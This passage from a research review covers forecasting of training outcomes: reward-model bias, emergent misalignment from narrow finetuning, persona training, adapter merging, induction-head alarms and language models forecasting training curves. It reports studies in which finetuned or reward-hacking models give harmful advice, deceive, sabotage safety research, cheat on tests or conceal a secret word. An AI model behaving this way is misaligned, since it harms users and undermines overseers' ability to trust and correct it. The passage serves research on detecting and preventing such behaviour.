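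To rule out differences in later training, Christian's team turned instruction-tuned versions of those two language models into reward models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, then narrowed and stabilised about a third of the way through training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, each recording which of two answers somebody preferred. Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both Llama and Gemma after that much data. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve features of the original language model.

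The bias could enter a finished model twice, through the starting model, which determines the share before RL in the formula for the coding agent, and through the reward model, which contributes to R. Suppose a starting model favours "freedom" over "love" by two to one, and a reward model from the same family scores "freedom" 0.05 higher. With β at 0.05, RL multiplies the odds by e, raising them to about 5.4 to one. A penalty that holds the model close to its starting point would limit the reward model's effect but preserve the starting model's bias.

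Christian and colleagues found the bias in reward models and then traced it back to the underlying language models, rather than forecasting it. Their method could now support a forecast, since a language model's word probabilities are available before anyone turns it into a reward model. The gap between "freedom" and "love" appeared in every comparison of Llama and Gemma language models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it mostly grew with size. Most of the evidence is still about single words, which may not predict well how a reward model scores a long answer.

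### Narrow training with broad effects

Pretraining may also explain why a small amount of bad data can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) named this effect emergent misalignment. In their best-known case, models finetuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a similar spread from reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw in the scoring) in RL of the kind used for commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful advice, deception and sabotage of safety research among the effects found in such studies.

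The leading explanation, which came after the results, is that narrow training selects a persona, a general character that the model can adopt, which then shapes its behaviour everywhere. This resembles the balance of fit and simplicity in Wurgaft's urns. Suppose that a model starts with a 1 per cent chance of acting as a malicious character and a 0.01 per cent chance of acting as one who is harmful only in medicine, and that both would give bad medical advice equally often. However many examples of bad medical advice the model trains on, the malicious character stays 100 times as likely as the narrow one, and it also misbehaves on other subjects. These figures are invented, and nobody has a list of a real model's personas with their starting probabilities.

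The framing of the training prompt changed the result in Anthropic's study, which fits this account. If a prompt permits an exploit, using it is no longer evidence of a character that cheats, so training is less likely to strengthen such a character.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to a forecast. Before the narrow finetuning, they recorded a model's activations, the internal values it computes, as it read each test question. From these values, they could predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be after finetuning. This could help forecasters predict where misalignment will appear, which is a smaller task than predicting whether a new dataset will cause it. In one finetuning experiment, they also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but did less broad damage,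 and found no convincing example.

### Training for good behaviour

If bad behaviour spreads through personas, good behaviour should too. Jagadeesh's team at OpenAI tested this with synthetic conversations about difficult situations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. They designed the conversations to reward 15 traits, among them truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. They replaced 5 per cent of one model's ordinary RL data with these conversations, and trained a baseline model on ordinary data alone with the same amount of compute.

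The first model did better on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations that were not part of its training, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A stricter version used only health conversations for the 5 per cent and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and 14 of the improvements were significant. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a set of questions from Betley's work, the alignment score rose from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that could be due to chance.

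These results support the forecast that good behaviour spreads across subjects. However, the training was narrow only in its subject. It rewarded general traits such as honesty, and many of the evaluations measured honesty in other settings. In emergent misalignment, behaviour generalises further, from writing insecure code to giving harmful advice. The paper also presents the hypothesis and the results together, and it doesn't give the models' sizes.

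The team also found that OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 that did well on one alignment evaluation were only slightly more likely to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but too weak for a forecaster to infer one disposition from another with any confidence. If a single persona governed a model's behaviour, the correlation should be stronger, so this result limits how much a single persona can explain.

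The trained traits were also harder to change. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on all 12 domains fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. After finetuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the trained model's score again fell less than the baseline's. A forecast of emergent misalignment therefore has to account for both earlier alignment training and the harmful data.

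### Whether separate effects add up

A forecaster who knows the effect of each dataset would like to add them together. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, offer some evidence on when this works. They combined finetuned models by arithmetic on their adapters, which are small sets of weight changes added to an otherwise frozen model. With a mixing weight λ, the merged change is

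$$\Delta W = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_1 + \lambda\,\Delta W_2$$

Their four misaligned models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. One version of each had been finetuned on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. All four gave misaligned answers to general questions about subjects such as boredom or ruling the world, while the original models gave none. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgements matched a human's on 90 per cent of a sample of 62.

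The researchers merged the medical version with the financial one and, separately, with a harmless adapter of matched size. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of a baseline. The baseline is the weighted average of the two parents' rates for the financial merge, and the medical version's original rate for the harmless merge.

| Base model and merge partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 |
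|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, financial | 89% | 84% | 95% |
| Qwen, harmless | 78% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama, financial | 92% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama, harmless | 77% | 30% | 1% |

Simple averaging predicts a merged model's misalignment well when both parent models are misaligned. It is less accurate when one parent is harmless. It would then predict that 90, 75 and 50 per cent of the misalignment remains when the misaligned parent supplies those shares of the weights, but almost none remains in an equal mix.

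The narrow behaviour lasted longer than the broad one. At λ = 0.4, the Qwen medical model kept 10 per cent of its broad misalignment but 37 per cent of its tendency to give bad medical answers. Across four misaligned models and seven mixing weights, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of 28 cases, and the broad behaviour did so in none. A developer who merged a suspect adapter with a harmless one and tested only for broad misalignment could therefore conclude too early that the model was safe.

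Merging separately trained models did not reproduce an ability that came from joint training. Zhou and Rodolà studied activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. One oracle had trained on classifying activations, a second on answering questions about system prompts, and a third on both tasks. None had trained on the test task, which was to recover a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. With Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle got 23.7 per cent right, while neither single-task oracle got more than 9.5 per cent. No merge of the single-task oracles exceeded 12.6 per cent.

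The reason is that the best weighted combination of the two single-task adapters' weight changes could reproduce only 37 per cent of the joint adapter's squared size. The base model scored zero when the researchers added only the missing part, but adding that part to the best combination restored the full ability. Measuring each adapter separately would not have revealed the missing part. These experiments merge weights after training, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained one model on both harmful datasets, or on a harmful dataset followed by a beneficial one.

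## How forecasts are tested and scored

Researchers often publish a prediction about training together with the result that confirms it, as OpenAI's team did for the spread of good behaviour. Readers then can't tell whether the researchers adjusted the prediction, the measurement or the choice of experiments after seeing the outcome. Some tests leave less room for this than others. From weakest to strongest, they are:

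| Test | What it helps to rule out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a known result | Very little, since many explanations can fit one result | The four causes of inverse scaling |
| Predicting held-out conditions | A formula that only fits noise in its own data | Wurgaft's formula for urns |
| Confirming a new prediction | A theory built around the result | Ungrokking |
| Passing a blind test fixed in advance | Changes to the rule or the scoring afterwards | Ruan's formulas, tested on models released later |
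| Holding at the scale of leading models | A pattern that exists only in small models | OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 |

Researchers can register a forecast about a tiny model before training it, or fit a formula to a huge model afterward, so the size of the model doesn't show whether the forecast came first. Success at large scale counts most when researchers also fixed the forecast in advance.

### What a useful warning requires

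Some forecasters watch a training run and raise an alarm when they expect an ability to appear. The lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the ability's appearance, so an alarm at step 5,000 for an ability that appears at step 6,000 has a lead time of 1,000 steps. An alarm raised after the ability appears gets no credit, and if the ability appears without any alarm, the forecaster is scored as having missed it.

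Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm still goes off. A rule that raises an alarm at step 5,000 of every run would look excellent if every run went on to acquire the ability. Researchers need control runs in which the ability cannot form. They can create these by removing from the training data whatever makes the ability useful, or by using a network that cannot express it. Runs that simply ended before the ability appeared make poor controls, because it might have appeared with more training.

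A forecast should also give a range. Interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, so 90 per cent intervals should contain it about nine times in ten. One way to set the width is to forecast training runs set aside for calibration, measure the errors, and choose a width that would have covered about 90 per cent of them. The width also matters, because a range from the first training step to the last always contains the true value.

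Small samples make all these measures imprecise. If a rule raises no false alarms in 10 control runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 per cent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. With no false alarms in 33 control runs, the limit is about 9 per cent.

### Forecasting induction in individual runs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, applied these measures to induction heads. If the previous-token head of an induction circuit forms early enough, it could be used to predict that copying is about to appear.

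The main experiment used two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language that often repeated earlier passages. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. Copying counted as present once the model's advantage in predicting repeated random text was at least 2 nats in two consecutive checks. Howe had first set the threshold at half of each run's best score, but a single late outlier in a Pythia run distorted that measure.

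Thirty models had the same settings but different random seeds. Fifteen more served as controls. Ten of the controls trained on the same language without the repeated passages, so copying was not useful. The other five had only one layer, so they could not form an induction head.

All 30 models learned to copy, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama's equation would predict the same step for every one of them, since it uses only the training settings. The alarm did much better, but so at first sight did a simple rule based on the training loss:

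| What sets off the alarm | Rank correlation with arrival time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| The previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| The training loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss rule had an advantage because its threshold was chosen with hindsight. It ranked the runs as well as the attention head did, but it mostly detected copying as it was happening, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison, and by that measure the attention head had no advantage. The preprint reports this as a failed prediction and recommends reporting correlation and lead time together. Slight early improvements in copying itself did not help predict timing (correlation −0.03).

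Howe used 15 of the seeds to calibrate the ranges and the other 15 to test them. The ranges were typically 300 steps wide and contained the true arrival time in all 15 tests. Arrival times across all 30 seeds spanned 1,750 steps, so the alarm removed most of the uncertainty about an individual run.

### Blind tests and a trap

Howe then finalized the whole rule and recorded it in a public code repository before training new models. The rule forecasts that copying will appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In one blind test, the network was wider and the text contained less repetition. Copying appeared within the forecast range in all 10 models, and the test required only seven. In another blind test, a new artificial language replaced the old one, and copying appeared within the range in nine out of 10 models. Six control runs produced no false alarms.

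These results are good for small samples, but 10 correct ranges out of 10 are still compatible with a true coverage of 74 per cent. The author's repository is also weaker evidence of timing than a record held by an outside body.

The control runs were an easy test of the alarm. In the original language, outside the repeated passages, each token depends only on the one before it, so a head that looks one place further back is useless unless there is something to copy. Howe had expected the head to form in the control runs anyway and set off false alarms, but it never did.

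So Howe designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. This makes a previous-token head useful even when copying is impossible. The head formed in all 10 control runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, and caused a false alarm each time.

A combined rule solved this problem by raising an alarm only if the head had formed and copying had begun to improve at the same check. Copying performance alone briefly gave a false alarm in two of the 10 runs that later learned to copy. The combined rule produced no false alarms in the 10 trap controls or the 10 controls without repetition. It also put the 10 successful trap runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe specified the rule before the test, but designed the trap language only after two earlier versions had failed to work as intended.

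The fixed delay between alarm and copying turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving the learning rate multiplied it by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm typically came after about 84 per cent of the steps needed to learn copying. This suggested a proportional rule:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}, \qquad \text{range } 1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \text{ to } 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

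Howe registered the range and tested it on five models trained with a new learning rate, and it was right for all five. But the proportional rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives a range from about step 6,100 to step 7,480. That range is nearly 1,400 steps wide, while the arrival times of the 30 original models spanned only 1,750 steps.

Existing language models from three families, with up to a billion parameters, also formed the same head before they could copy. For example, OLMo-2 had the head but could not yet copy after a billion training tokens, and it could copy by the checkpoint at 21 billion. Checkpoints so far apart give only a rough idea of how long before copying the head forms. Baherwani's team used Pythia models with ten seeds per size, so Howe's argument that public models cannot test forecasts for individual seeds, because there is only one run per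 configuration, is too strong. However, the early Pythia checkpoints may be too far apart to show when each seed forms induction heads.

The method would be hard to apply to a leading model. Most abilities have no known precursor, and a developer that trains one large model has no matching runs in which the ability is blocked. A forecast of when an ability will appear also doesn't show whether it will last. For example, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model's induction score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

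### Earlier warning signs

Howe's alarm builds on work by Olsson and colleagues, who identified the previous-token head as a forerunner of induction but did not score it as a forecast. Other researchers had looked for warning signs that don't require knowledge of a particular circuit. According to Howe, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network would grok, but not when. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) identified developmental stages in transformers with the local learning coefficient, which reflects how freely the parameters can vary without raising the loss. They did this after the fact, so their results have no lead time to score.

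In Howe's own tests on 466 grokking runs, parameter norm gave useful warnings in ordinary runs, but its median lead time fell to zero when an experiment held the norm at a fixed value. A forecaster that combined several signals also failed, because the experiment disturbed the signals that had suppressed false alarms. A probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in runs that only looked as if they were about to generalise.

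The best method under the changed conditions combined that probe with a range of norms in which generalisation is possible. The range came from earlier research on the mechanism and was not fitted to the new data. This combination gave 12,400 steps of warning. Another signal seemed better at first, with a lead of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms in a registered follow-up test and turned out to have been detecting mainly the experimenters' interventions.

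### Language models as forecasters

Developers could also ask an AI system to read the records of a training run and forecast the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs. The models saw the first 20 per cent of each run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code. They then predicted the loss or reward at eight later points. The team scored each forecast against the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the last value will not change:

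$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of repeating the last value}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than repeating the last value has a skill of zero. A skill of 0.70 means that the error is 30 per cent of the baseline's. The team averaged the error ratios across runs before converting them to skill:

| Type of run | Best language model | Best method that extrapolates the curve |
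|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Finetuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The language models have only a small advantage on smooth loss curves, because the shape of the curve is enough to predict most of what follows. Reward curves are noisier, and knowing what the experiment is about helps to predict them. Giving Claude Opus 5, the best model on these runs, the description and code raised its skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Runs shared by the public were hard for every method to predict, mainly because their owners had recorded too few measurements.

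Records of similar experiments improved forecasts more than extra effort did. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given three complete related runs, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39 per cent. Giving models a programming environment and a literature search made little difference. A specialised curve predictor given the same three runs did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol (0.82 against 0.80), so the gain came mostly from the records.

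In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had to predict the effect of a change they had not yet seen. The team trained 72 small language models and, in half of them, froze part of the network after the observed section of the curve. From a description of the change, both models correctly chose which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would add 0.098 nats to the loss, and it added 0.116. These forecasts were based on the mechanism of training, but all 36 pairs involved the same change, so always choosing the run without freezing would also have got every pair right.

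The models were much worse at predicting failure. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was only 2 per cent of the training budget away, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one 73 per cent of the time. With false alarms allowed on one healthy run in five, no monitor caught more than 41 per cent of the failures, except one that read the measurement used to define many of them. A standard statistical method did at least as well at this as the language models.

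### Predicting a run before it starts

The *Tea Leaves* forecasts begin once a fifth of the training budget is spent. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, tried to predict results from the planned settings alone. They used TabPFN, a neural network that reads past training runs as rows of a table and fills in the missing result for a new row, with no change to its own weights. They compared it with NCPL, a language model finetuned for the same purpose, and with a fitted formula like that of Hoffmann and colleagues. The runs came from Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, and from a collection called StepLaw. The average errors in the final loss, in nats, were:

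| Method | Marin, sizes already seen | Marin, larger models | StepLaw, sizes already seen | StepLaw, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.0080 | 0.0178 | 0.0063 | 0.0227 |
| NCPL, as rerun by Li and Liu | 0.0115 | 0.0189 | 0.0096 | 0.0204 |
| Fitted formula | 0.0285 | 0.0205 | 0.0234 | 0.0257 |

TabPFN is clearly best when the new run resembles the old ones. On larger models, its error more than doubles while the formula's stays about the same, so TabPFN loses most of its advantage where developers would most want a forecast.

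Li and Liu also used the records of smaller models to predict the average accuracy of models with 750 million and one billion parameters on ten benchmarks. TabPFN's typical error was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for XGBoost, a standard statistical method. The forecasts for the billion-parameter models were 2.4 points too low on average. Many of those models scored higher than any in the earlier records, and a method that learns from examples has little basis for predicting scores outside the range of those examples.

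Li and Liu's most demanding test was on a model still in training. Marin's "Hero Run" is a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. On 25 August 2026, when training was 3.84 per cent complete, Li and Liu fixed a forecast of the rest of the loss curve. Over the next 14 checkpoints, the forecast's average error was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law, and all 14 losses fell within its 90 per cent range.

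The comparison with the scaling law is uneven because TabPFN was given measurements from the start of the run and the law was not. Without those measurements, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than the law's. The 14 points also lie on one smooth curve, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after the first two results were in.

Scoring stopped at 14.61 per cent of training, and on 24 September the public log listed the run as crashed. The forecast for the finished model, a loss of 2.03 with a range from 1.85 to 2.46, therefore remains untested. The loss had already fallen to 2.25, so the range would count as correct even if the loss fell no further in the rest of training.

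### Forecasts published by developers

Marin also publishes forecasts of its own models before training them. Its Delphi series, which van Adrichem's team used to test hints, includes a model with 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, a registered forecast from much smaller runs predicted that model's final loss to within 0.2 per cent, using a 300th of the compute. The error was at most 0.006 nats if the loss was between 2 and 3 nats. Li and Liu later applied TabPFN to the Delphi series. Its prediction for the largest model's loss was off by 0.032, but its average error over seven models was half that of Marin's earlier forecast.

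Marin also forecast the loss of a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before the launch, and the actual loss was reportedly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The difference counts as forecast error even though a lower loss is good for the developer, and the smaller the error, the better the forecast.

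These are forecasts of loss; to forecast abilities, Marin uses a version of the two-step method. It extrapolates a gradual measure, such as the probability of the correct option on a multiple-choice test, and converts it into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. The gradual measure improves even below about $10^{21}$ FLOPs, where accuracy stays near chance. Marin applies the method to MMLU, mathematical word problems and a programming test, but for the 25-billion-parameter model it reports an error only for the loss.

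The 25-billion-parameter Delphi model is a research model with no instruction tuning. To test a leading commercial system the same way, its developer would have to publish a dated forecast of specific abilities before training, then report the results whether or not the forecast was correct.

### Expert forecasts

Experts forecast AI progress without access to a particular model's training records. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so this result doesn't show how well either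 group predicted AI benchmarks.

A newer survey asks about a specific benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these median forecasts, from a starting point of 1.5 hours:

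| Group | Task length by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts expected task length to more than double by the end of 2026, then take until 2030 to grow by about the same proportion again. These medians imply a sharp slowdown, although they come from separate questions and may not be consistent with each other. The forecasts for 2026 cannot be scored until the year is over.
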